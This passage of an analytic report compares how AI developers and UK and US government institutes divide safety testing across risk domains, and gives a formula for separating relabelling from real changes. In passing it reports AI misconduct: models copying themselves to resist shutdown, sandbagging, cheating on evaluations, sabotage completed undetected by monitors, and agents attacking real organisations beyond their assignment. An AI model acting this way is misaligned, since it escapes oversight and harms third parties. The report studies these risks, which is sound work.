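| Collusion | 8 | 0 | Outside |
| Total | 79 | 36 | |

Despite its name, the "Uncontrolled AI R&D" section fits misalignment better than autonomy. In 2025 the laboratory defined the risk as a model that appears aligned during development while secretly pursuing another goal, and in 2026 the section is mostly about agents that pick up unsafe habits as they accumulate memories and tools. Misalignment has the most pages in both versions, 20 and 16, if this section is included, but cyber has the most in both if it is left out.

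Shanghai AI Laboratory gives persuasion much more attention than the American companies do. The first version has nine pages on it and the second has five, while no Anthropic card in the earlier count had more than two. The laboratory had found in 2025 that most of the models could influence people effectively enough to need stronger protections.

The biological and chemical section seems to be missing mainly because the format changed. Liu and colleagues call the new version an update, and their overview table, which uses colour to mark the areas they updated or added to, still lists three biological and chemical tests, as well as collusion. The laboratory kept biology on its list of risks, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own.

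The update also includes material other than model tests, such as methods for repairing software flaws and making models harder to persuade. Its tests don't always cover new models. For self-replication, the laboratory used the same 21 model variants as in 2025, with a new scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down copies of the agent's service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded by setting up a separate copy in 70% of runs.

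Leaving out two areas changes the shares of all the others. Cyber's share of the pages in the six domains rises from 24% to 28%, although its section is seven pages shorter. If biology and chemistry are also removed from the 2025 total, cyber's share falls from 30% to 28%. A partial update is therefore comparable only with the same areas of the earlier report.

The update may still reflect a smaller change in priorities. Liu and colleagues list 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but publish no new biological or chemical results for them and give no reason in the introduction or the change log. In July 2025, the laboratory could not rule out that most models already needed stronger protections in this area and called for more detailed work, so biology would have been a natural choice for the next round of tests.

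## What government testers examined

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models that were already on the market. British and American government institutes test some models before release, and no single company's safety framework determines which domains they cover. In 2024 both institutes tested models for skill in biology, hacking and AI development. Since late 2025 the UK institute has also tested several models for misalignment, while the American tests reported in developers' cards have been in biology and cybersecurity.

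### Two institutes with voluntary access

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its department had only one AI researcher in June 2023, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It is one of the few testers with a public budget, but it doesn't divide that budget by domain.

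The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

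Government testers need a company's consent to access its models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. A gap in the government record can therefore reflect a company's decision rather than the institute's priorities.

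Very little of the work is public. The UK institute had studied more than 30 systems by December 2025, but the two institutes seem to have published only two detailed joint reports on pre-release tests, both from late 2024.

### The April 2024 exercise

The UK institute's first published results came from tests of five language models in April 2024. All five were already in public use, so these were not pre-deployment tests. By then the institute had tested at least one frontier model before its release, but its progress report doesn't name the model or give any results.

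The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes four groups of tests:

- *Cyber:* 105 capture-the-flag puzzles, of which 83 were for high-school students, 12 were for university students, and ten were new and private.
- *Chemistry and biology:* more than 600 private questions written by experts, in three groups on biology and one on chemistry.
- *Agents:* software tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours.
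- *Safeguards:* harmful questions, asked plainly and then with simple jailbreaks.

The third group is classed as autonomy in the fixed coding because the institute wanted to know whether models could act in ways that people might find hard to control. The institute's progress report, published the same day, calls this group "Autonomous Systems". Persuasion and misalignment propensity do not appear.

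The institute used about six times as many chemistry and biology questions as cyber puzzles. The difference in work may have been even larger, because the institute took 95 of the 105 puzzles from public collections, whereas it had all the science questions written privately and had human experts answer a sample of them, with up to an hour for each.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes then ran pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. The institutes gave the companies their initial findings before release and published the full reports afterwards.

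The next table applies the page rule used for the system cards to both reports.

| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pages | o1, pages |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 6 (21%) | 7 (24%) |
| Cyber | 14 (50%) | 12 (41%) |
| Autonomy | 8 (29%) | 10 (34%) |
| Chemical, persuasion, misalignment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |
| Safeguard tests (not in total) | 8 | 0 |

"Autonomy" here is the institutes' category of software and AI development. The American half of it was MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning tasks.

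Cyber takes up the most pages in both reports, partly because both institutes wrote about it. In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state that the UK institute was not publishing its biological findings, so the six pages on biology cover only the American test, which used part of LAB-Bench. The contents list of the o1 report also includes only American biological tests, and it is unclear whether the UK institute ran any.

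The domains are more evenly split when counted by named tests. The US institute used three public benchmarks: LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking and MLAgentBench for AI development. The UK institute added its own test collections for cyber and software, so each report has one biological test, two cyber tests and two autonomy tests. With only five tests, the shares are as unstable as those for xAI's short cards.

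US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1's cyber abilities by running it ten times on each of Cybench's 40 puzzles. It solved 45% of them at least once, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. On 47 British challenges, o1 did no better than earlier models. It had trouble using software tools during the tests, so these scores may understate its ability.

The o1 report has no chapter on safeguards, possibly because the institutes tested a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public model. Even so, counting safeguards as an area would show a drop in government testing from four areas to three within a month.

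OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that both institutes tested the model before release and that the card leaves those tests out. A count based on the card alone would include no government tests, while the institutes' report has five.

### The Trends Report, by page and by figure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarizes two years of testing. It gives results by domain and date but does not name most of the models. This table sorts the report's chapters and figures by the fixed coding.

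| Domain | Pages | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 7 (39%) | 5 (33%) |
| Cyber | 3 (17%) | 4 (27%) |
| Autonomy | 2 (11%) | 3 (20%) |
| Persuasion | 4 (22%) | 3 (20%) |
| Misalignment | 2 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 15 |
| Safeguard tests (not in total) | 6 | 3 |

The page column leaves out a four-page chapter on agents, which covers several domains. The figure column includes two of its charts, one on software tasks from the autonomy tests and one on the length of cyber tasks. Both columns leave out the summary charts at the front and the material on emotional dependence, finance and open-source models.

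Biology and chemistry come first by either measure. The institute tested how well models could answer scientific questions, find DNA sequences for plasmids (small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering), write laboratory protocols, and troubleshoot with and without images. It also had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using a model as for people who had only the internet.

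Chemistry gets much more attention here than in most system cards. The institute has more than 280 open-ended questions on each of chemistry and biology, with experts' scores for both sets. Three of the five figures show separate results for the two subjects, and the other two cover only biology. Splitting the shared figures evenly gives chemistry 1.5 figures and biology 3.5. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI reported no chemical tests of their own for Opus 4.6 and Astra.

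The chapter on "loss of control" covers self-replication and sandbagging, which the fixed coding assigns to autonomy and misalignment respectively. For self-replication, the institute ran a capability evaluation that gave models simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025.

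To study sandbagging, it first told models to underperform and checked whether monitors could detect it. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own past tests for models underperforming unprompted. It found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. None of these results appears in a figure, so misalignment has a figure count of zero despite two pages of findings.

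The safeguards chapter is one of the few places where a tester reports its effort in hours. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. In a separate comparison within one model, a jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for another kind of misuse. These times are useful for measuring how well companies protect different domains but, like the six hours spent on GPT-5.5, they don't show how much time the institute spent on each domain overall.

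These counts should not be added to those for pre-deployment evaluations. The institute had access to some models before release, but the charts don't distinguish those results from later ones. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also describes testing "before and after deployment" without separating the two.

### Persuasion research and release testing

The UK institute's largest persuasion study measured how conversations with models changed people's political views. It had more than 76,000 participants, about 20 times as many as OpenAI surveyed about GPT-4o's voice. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training aimed at persuasion had a bigger effect, and small open-source models with this training could rival much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

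The study examined what makes models persuasive, and the institute trained some of the models itself. It was not a check on a particular product before release, so the fixed coding does not count it as a pre-deployment test for persuasion. Its results help explain why a developer might want such a test.

The institute's work on elections also examined how people use existing products. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount.

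Five posts in the institute's blog list, which runs to October 2026, carry the label "Human Influence". They cover human-like AI, chatbots and voters, persuasion, flattery, and whether a model discloses that it is an AI. None announces a pre-release test of a named model. The institute may have run such tests privately, but the public evidence shows a large research programme on persuasion and no pre-release testing.

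The PDF and web versions of the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classify persuasion differently. The PDF has two "key domains", one for chemistry and biology and one for cyber, and puts persuasion under "societal impacts". In the web version, persuasion is a third key domain. Readers who count by heading could therefore disagree about whether the institute treats persuasion as a main risk.

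The institute's description of its research areas raises a similar problem. It lists "manipulating humans" under autonomy, as a way for a model to escape control, and has a separate area for the use of AI to influence people's views. Under the coding rule, the separate area counts as persuasion, but "manipulating humans" would usually count as misalignment because nobody is using the model to manipulate others.

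### Tests of named models, 2025 and 2026

After the joint report on o1, the evidence on particular models comes mostly from short posts by the UK institute and from developers' cards.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute published findings from alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Only the Opus 4.5 testing clearly took place before release. That model's system card also reports the institute's alignment work. CAISI took part in biological red-teaming of the same model.

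The division was similar for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The UK institute tested alignment, and CAISI worked on biology and cyber. Anthropic also says that both institutes examined CBRN risks, but gives no details of the UK institute's part.

Testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April, was divided differently. CAISI tested biology and cyber, while the UK institute tested hacking ability and the cyber safeguards. For GPT-5.6, in July, the UK institute also tested alignment and monitorability. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra includes two evaluations by the UK institute, both of which count as misalignment testing.

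Counting the institute's own posts would give a very different impression. Four posts from 2026 have titles about evaluating a single named model. Three, on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, are about cyber. The fourth is about Astra attacking targets outside its assignment in simulations. The alignment tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 have no post of their own in the list.

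Including general research posts narrows the gap. From January to October 2026 there were about ten posts on cyber, seven or eight on alignment, control and oversight, two on chemistry and biology, and two on human influence. Some are hard to classify from their titles, and a post on a research method may be unrelated to release testing.

### Did the UK institute widen while CAISI stayed put?

The British half of this hypothesis holds up fairly well. The April 2024 exercise and the two joint reports contain no tests of misalignment propensity. Since November 2025 the institute has tested alignment in Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 and Astra. The 2024 tests under "agents" and "AI development" measured whether a model could complete tasks, while the newer ones include checks of what it does without being told to misbehave, so a change of headings can't explain the difference. An April 2026 post,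 for example, concerns whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

UK alignment testing did not begin for all developers at once. The GPT-5.5 card reports no such test, although the institute had already done this work for Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI had not asked for it, or the institute had too little time, or the results went unpublished.

The institute was also concerned about uncontrolled AI before it began testing for it. In 2024 it was planning work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. Part of the change was therefore a move from studying the risk in theory to testing for it.

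The institute kept testing its older domains as it added new ones. Its director lists cyber, chemistry and biology, and alignment as areas where it deepened its tests in 2025 (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*).

Some of its findings on misalignment came from cyber tests. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Under the coding rule, the original tests still count as cyber tests. The October investigation deliberately studied misalignment, but it came after the incident and was not a release test.

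The American half of the hypothesis is weaker. In 2024 the US institute tested AI development in both joint exercises and safeguards in the first, as well as weapons and cyber. By 2026 the developers' cards mention it only for biology and cyber. If those cards were complete, CAISI would have narrowed its work, and "stayed with" would be the wrong description.

CAISI has also done work that fits neither weapons nor hacking ability. In an update on its partnerships with the two governments, OpenAI credits CAISI with finding new ways to compromise its systems by chaining several software exploits together with attacks on the AI itself. This work examined whether an outsider could take over someone's AI agent. It is closest to a safeguard test in the cyber domain because it measured a product's protections. In the same update, OpenAI describes the UK institute, rather than CAISI, as red-teaming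 its biological safeguards, so the two governments' roles were less fixed than the 2026 cards suggest.

There is still no public sign of an American test for misalignment propensity in these models. This is the best evidence of a real difference between the institutes, but CAISI publishes little and may have run such tests without reporting them.

### New names and new mandates

Both renamings replaced "safety" with something nominally narrower, which might suggest that testing would cover fewer domains. Beaumont describes the UK institute's new name as reflecting a "clearer, more focused remit".

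The renaming does not seem to have narrowed the institute's work on dangerous capabilities and misalignment, although it may have affected subjects outside the six domains counted here. That year, the institute produced a benchmark for self-replication, tested ways to detect sandbagging, published its persuasion study and reported alignment tests of three Claude models. Its current research areas include alignment, control, autonomy and human influence.

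In addition to the American name change, NIST says CAISI renegotiated its agreements to follow directives from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. It says their purpose is to understand national security risks, encourage voluntary improvements by companies, and track international competition in AI. The new agreements also support tests in classified settings.

The evidence that this changed the tests is weaker. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already reviewed the transcripts of o1's hacking attempts in December 2024, when CAISI still had its old name. Biology and cyber were the first two subjects in the earliest joint report. The main visible difference is that the cards no longer mention American tests of AI development. CAISI may have stopped those tests because of its mandate, or continued them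 without publishing the results.

CAISI and the UK institute continued to work together where their interests overlapped. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models. The assessment fit CAISI's interest in international competition and the UK institute's existing work comparing the cyber abilities of open and closed models.

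### How selective publication biases the count

Biology is probably the most undercounted domain in the reports on single models, because detailed results could help somebody build a weapon. As a rough illustration, the UK institute wrote nine pages on its cyber tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on its biological tests. If it had also written nine pages on biology, biology would have overtaken cyber, with 15 of 37 pages to cyber's 14.

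The Trends Report leaves out the names of models and the details of dangerous tasks, which allowed the institute to discuss biology at length. This helps explain why biology ranks first there and cyber first in the joint reports. The main change between 2024 and 2025 was in how the institute published its results, so comparing the two directly would misleadingly suggest a large shift from cyber to biology.

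Developers' cards report alignment tests that the UK institute did not announce separately, but they can omit other tests because each developer decides which government results to include. The Astra card lists no CAISI evaluation among its biological and cyber tests, even though CAISI tested GPT-5.5 in both domains five months earlier. CAISI may not have tested Astra, its work may have been classified, or OpenAI may have left it out, as it had for o1.

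A report that a test took place is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of a report. A published alignment test shows that the UK institute moved into misalignment testing, though the extent of that move is unknown. The claim that CAISI kept to biology and cyber rests on the absence of other reports, and a single declassified evaluation in another domain could disprove it. In a count by domain, it is safest to record an institute with no published test as "not reported" and to use zero only when the institute or the developer says that nobody ran one.

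## Separating relabelling from real changes in effort

A domain's share of testing can change because a developer tested that domain more or less, or because it filed the same tests under another heading. An analyst can separate the two by calculating the domain's share in an earlier and a later system card, first by the developer's headings and then by a fixed coding of the tests, and comparing the changes.

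### The formula

Let h be the domain's share by heading and f its share by fixed coding, with 1 for the earlier card and 2 for the later one:

part due to relabelling = (h₂ − h₁) − (f₂ − f₁)

Suppose autonomy's share of testing falls from 20% to 10% when tests are classified by heading, but only from 20% to 18% when they are classified by a fixed coding scheme. A change in the tests then explains two points of the ten-point fall, and relabelling explains the other eight.

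All four shares need to be calculated from a total that covers every risk domain, regardless of the headings used. If the total covers only one chapter, moving a test to another chapter removes it from the total, and the remaining domains' shares rise even if their testing has not changed.

The formula assumes that a coder can recognise the same tests, or at least tests for the same harm, in both cards. This is often possible even when a test has changed. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test for the Mythos 5.1 card, and the ranking of two older models reversed, with Opus 5 going from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. The updated version still counts as the same biological test.

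Matching fails when a card gives too little detail about a test. A coder might put a vaguely described deception test under persuasion in the old card and a similar test under misalignment in the new one. The fixed coding would then show a shift between domains that never happened, and the formula would count it as a real change in effort.

Even with perfect matching, f₂ − f₁ measures only the change in published testing.

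### Cyber in Anthropic's cards: gone, growing or shrinking

In the Opus 4.6 card, evaluations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy take up about 36 pages, nine of them on cyber. The corresponding chapter of the Mythos 5.1 card has no pages on cyber. Someone who counted pages by heading could conclude that Anthropic had stopped testing for cyber risk just as it released its model most capable of hacking.

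In fact the tests had moved to a chapter of their own. The risk domains have 104 pages in the February card and 93 in the September card, which gives these shares for cyber:

- By heading: 9/104 = 8.7%, then 0/93 = 0%, a change of −8.7 points.
- By fixed coding: 9/104 = 8.7%, then 14/93 = 15.1%, a change of +6.4 points.
- Due to relabelling: −8.7 − 6.4 = −15.1 points.

The relabelling part is as large as cyber's whole share in September, because the old heading misses all 14 pages.

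The growth under fixed coding also needs a closer look, since half of those pages concern safeguards.

| What one counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5.1 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber pages in the policy chapter | 9 | 0 | Disappearance |
| All cyber pages | 9 | 14 | Growth |
| All cyber pages except safeguards | 9 | 7 | Decline |
| Descriptions of capability tests only | 7 | 6 | Little change |

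Capability tests take up seven pages for Opus 4.6 and six for Mythos 5.1, a difference within the error of the page rule. The full nine pages for Opus 4.6 include two on threat models and methods, so comparing all nine with the six for Mythos 5.1 would exaggerate the drop to a third. Anthropic reported CyberGym in another chapter in February, and counting it would add at most one page to the Opus 4.6 figure.

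The growth in safeguard testing looks real. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, and sent more than 6,500 requests. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model per task and go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it.

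Anthropic had moved cyber out of the policy chapter in April because of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so the heading disappeared from that chapter as the subject became more important to the company.

*Claude Mythos The System Card*, a critique on LessWrong, offers a less flattering interpretation. It complains that cyber was not a major category in the rewritten policy, although Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the policy. It also considers whether Anthropic deliberately moved the concern to Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Anthropic confirms that the policy's requirements were not the reason it decided against a general release, so its most drastic response to cyber risk that spring had no basis in its main safety framework. This is a fair criticism of the framework, but it doesn't show that testing declined.

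### Persuasion at OpenAI: the tests ended

OpenAI reported two persuasion tests for GPT-4.5 and none in its 2026 flagship cards. Persuasion's share fell to zero by the same amount in both counts, so relabelling explains none of the drop.

Reclassification still seems to have caused the change, since tracked categories are the only ones OpenAI promises to test at every launch. Reclassifying a risk can therefore change the testing itself, and the formula will correctly count that change as real.

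The other likely causes do not fit the evidence well. The tests had not become too easy, since GPT-4.5 still failed to get a payment in many of its games. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as medium, so the company had no new threshold to respond to. From July 2025, the EU Code gave companies a reason to keep assessing manipulation. OpenAI may have continued some tests privately, but the public record is consistent with a decision to stop.

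### Influence campaigns at Anthropic: a new test

The simulated influence campaign that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 is a new test, not a relabelled one. The Opus 4.6 system card includes tests of malicious coding and computer use, but no similar test.

Anthropic files the one persuasion test in the Mythos 5.1 card under agentic safety, so a count by chapter would give persuasion a share of zero in both that card and the Opus 4.6 card. Under fixed coding, persuasion rises from zero to one test in 28, or 3.6%, a small real increase that the chapter count would miss.

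Anthropic's older test in this area was a safeguard test. A simulated user tried to get help with things like fake accounts and bot networks, and graders checked whether the model responded appropriately. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic replaced it with a broader set of 16 scenarios, each used for ten conversations, and began to count partial help as harmful. The influence campaign adds a test to the count because it measures what a helpful-only model can do, while the 16 scenarios only replace an existing test.

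### Nuclear and radiological risk: the heading went, the tests are unknown

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card had a heading for radiological and nuclear risks. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed that heading and renamed the section "CB evaluations", for chemical and biological. Anthropic published no radiological or nuclear tests in either card.

Some testing may well have continued. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to examine CBRN risks, which include nuclear ones. At OpenAI, testing became optional when nuclear risk moved to the research list. The company plans to address this risk by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. Both companies changed the label, but it is not known whether either changed its effort.

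### Model autonomy at OpenAI: partly renamed, partly narrowed

If we count by heading, OpenAI's "model autonomy" tests appear to stop after April 2025 and "AI self-improvement" tests appear to start. Under the fixed coding, we count both as autonomy tests, which removes most of the apparent change.

Even after accounting for relabelling, autonomy testing has narrowed. The autonomy tests in the GPT-5.5 and Astra cards all concern AI research, and none covers whether a model can copy itself and pay for its own computing, which ARC tested with GPT-4.

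Some of the missing testing may have moved to other domains. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and its long cyber exercises measure something close to that. The Astra card also includes a sandbox-escape test, which the fixed coding puts under misalignment. But no test clearly replaces the self-replication tests, so at least that part of the decline in published testing is probably real.

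### Sabotage tests at Anthropic: real growth under a steady heading

Anthropic has kept its sabotage tests in the alignment chapter since at least February 2026, although it changed the subheading from "Sabotage capability evaluations" to "Capabilities related to evading safeguards". The tests took up two pages in the Opus 4.6 card and four in the Mythos 5.1 card, so the growth does not come from relabelling.

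Counting pages by chapter can still put some in the wrong domain, because Anthropic uses the same results twice. The policy chapter of the September card discusses them again in a three-page update on alignment risk, so assigning the whole chapter to biology or autonomy would give autonomy 12 pages instead of nine. On one of the tests, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview had completed it undetected in 15% of attempts in both settings, against an older monitor.

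For Mythos Preview, the equivalent discussion is in a separate document, *Anthropic's Alignment Risk Update (2026)*, which covers the threat model and the specific ways harm could occur. It also mentions red-teaming of one important component of the company's monitoring system. A count limited to system cards leaves this work out, so misalignment's share may have fallen more after April than the tables show.

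### Reaching a threshold

Once a company has concluded that a model is dangerous in some domain, further evidence of the danger becomes less useful and evidence about safeguards becomes more useful. We therefore expect testing to move from capabilities to safeguards.

OpenAI's account of its own work supports this. The company first treated a model as "High" in biology in July 2025. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the higher "Critical" level in cyber. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had scaled up its robustness testing of safeguards and security controls, and compares this with the steps taken for biology a year earlier. Safeguards also take up a larger share of the Astra card than of the two previous cards.

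When a model passes a threshold and the protections are already in place, Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether the model passed.

But capability testing has not shrunk as much as this explanation predicts. OpenAI reported nine biological tests for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Astra, both long after the first High rating. It also worried that Astra had already been exposed to the answers to an existing cyber benchmark, so it built a new one from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

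One likely reason is that a higher threshold usually remains, such as Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if thresholds are the main influence on testing, its system cards after Astra's should report less cyber capability testing.

Safeguard testing can also grow before a model reaches the relevant threshold. Mythos 5.1 is still in the lower of Anthropic's two cyber tiers, yet half of its cyber chapter covers safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced new protections against cyber misuse even though its policy set no cyber threshold.

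Thresholds may have had their largest effect outside their own domains. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber in February 2026, and its published misalignment testing grew in each of the two flagship cards after GPT-5.5. After the Critical rating, OpenAI said it had to guard against both people misusing Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions.

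Claude Opus 4.5 came so close to the threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every more capable model. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed the threshold. A result in autonomy therefore led to work on misalignment, and a domain-by-domain count cannot show that connection.

### Tests that become too easy

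Anthropic dropped several tests from its system cards because they were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. On the hacking puzzles in Cybench, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single attempts and Mythos Preview in all of them. On CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Anthropic had dropped both tests by September.

Autonomy assessments relied more on judgement because the tests had saturated. On one research task, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic thought would take a human expert about 40 hours. Anthropic did not run these research tasks on Mythos 5.1.

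Relying on judgement also has problems. In the staff survey for Opus 4.6, five of the 16 participants initially thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. Each had either been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, so Anthropic reported a final result of zero. It describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer.

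Outside testing has moved in the same direction. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

In cyber, however, Anthropic replaced the old tests with harder ones. ExploitGym has 869 real software flaws, and for ExploitBench Anthropic ran 410 attempts to attack V8. The difference may be that a computer can check whether an attack worked, while no simple check shows whether a model has good research judgement. Harder tests can also saturate quickly. Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks on Firefox in several hundred attempts, but by September Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250.

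Saturation is not the only reason developers retire tests. Anthropic plans to drop its test of evading DNA screening because a good score may not mean the DNA would work in a living cell. Mythos 5.1 had not saturated the test, meeting all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

### Legal requirements

The law's effect is clearest in how Anthropic handles manipulation. Anthropic confirms that its two manipulation tiers come from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it now uses to comply with the EU Code as well as California's law. To reach the first tier, a model must be able to automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign. To reach the second, it must be able to run a whole operation with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit people's trust.

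When the company sent Mythos Preview to outside testers, it named the same four risks as the Code: cyber, loss of control, CBRN and harmful manipulation.

For Opus 5, Anthropic left out biological uplift trials but still ran the influence campaign test. A legal duty would explain this choice, but so would cost, since the test is automated and the trials need human participants.

The timing supports the legal explanation less well. The final Code dates from July 2025, but neither Opus 4.5 in November nor Opus 4.6 in February had an influence test. OpenAI put manipulation in its own legal framework in May 2026 but reported no test of it in July or September. The law can require a company to add a category, apparently without requiring it to publish a test. The legal explanation is therefore fairly strong for Anthropic's tiers and weaker for the influence test, and it doesn't help predict what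 OpenAI did.

### Incidents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led directly to at least one new test, which used planted targets in ExploitGym. OpenAI chose ExploitGym because its agents had been working on that evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face. Two other misalignment tests for Astra, one on speculation about other agents and one on a shared message board, also reflect what happened in the attack.

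These three tests account for only a small part of the growth in misalignment testing at OpenAI. Of Astra's 45 tests, 21 (47%) were for misalignment. Without these three, the share would be 18 of 42 (43%). If we also remove the two tests of how the model responds to blocked commands and warnings, the share is still 40%, twice what it was for GPT-5.5 in April.

The growth had also started before the attack. OpenAI's text on misalignment roughly doubled in length from the GPT-5.5 card to the GPT-5.6 card, and outside testing of GPT-5.6 had begun by early June. At Anthropic, misalignment's share of the pages peaked in April, three months before the attack, and was lower in September.

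Much of the response to the attack was work that does not show up in a count of tests. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. It says it did so because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

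Earlier incidents may have influenced cyber testing. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic mentions a spying campaign, probably run by a state, that was partly automated with AI, and criminals who used its models for extortion. It gives these cases as a reason it might have to reconsider its tests and protections. Cyber got its own chapter two months later, but Mythos Preview's hacking ability would probably have been enough reason for that without the incidents.

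### What evidence would tell the causes apart

The date a company began work on a test would help most. A test commissioned before July 2026 can't be a response to the Hugging Face attack, and a safeguard test planned months before a High rating was not simply a reaction to the rating. System cards rarely give these dates. OpenAI came close by disclosing that it built two of its misalignment tests after Astra's training ended.

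When a test disappears, a last published score near the maximum suggests saturation, while a middling score, as with OpenAI's persuasion games, suggests that the company had other priorities or doubted the test. Companies could show which explanation is right by running a retired test once more on a later model, or by explaining each retirement, as Anthropic did for CyberGym and the DNA test.

Comparing companies can help identify the effect of the law. A new legal duty applies to all the large developers at about the same time, whereas a threshold or an incident usually affects one first. If OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all began to publish manipulation tests within a few months of a legal deadline, the law would be the likely cause. Tests of less capable models are also useful evidence. A company has little scientific reason to run an expensive test on a model weaker than one it has already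 released, so if it does, it is probably following a rule.

To find out whether a threshold moves work from capability tests to safeguard tests or only adds safeguard work, we would need staff hours for both kinds of test before and after the rating. Such figures exist for some contracts. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives no matching figure for its cyber capability tests, so outsiders can see that safeguard testing grew but not whether it took time from other work.
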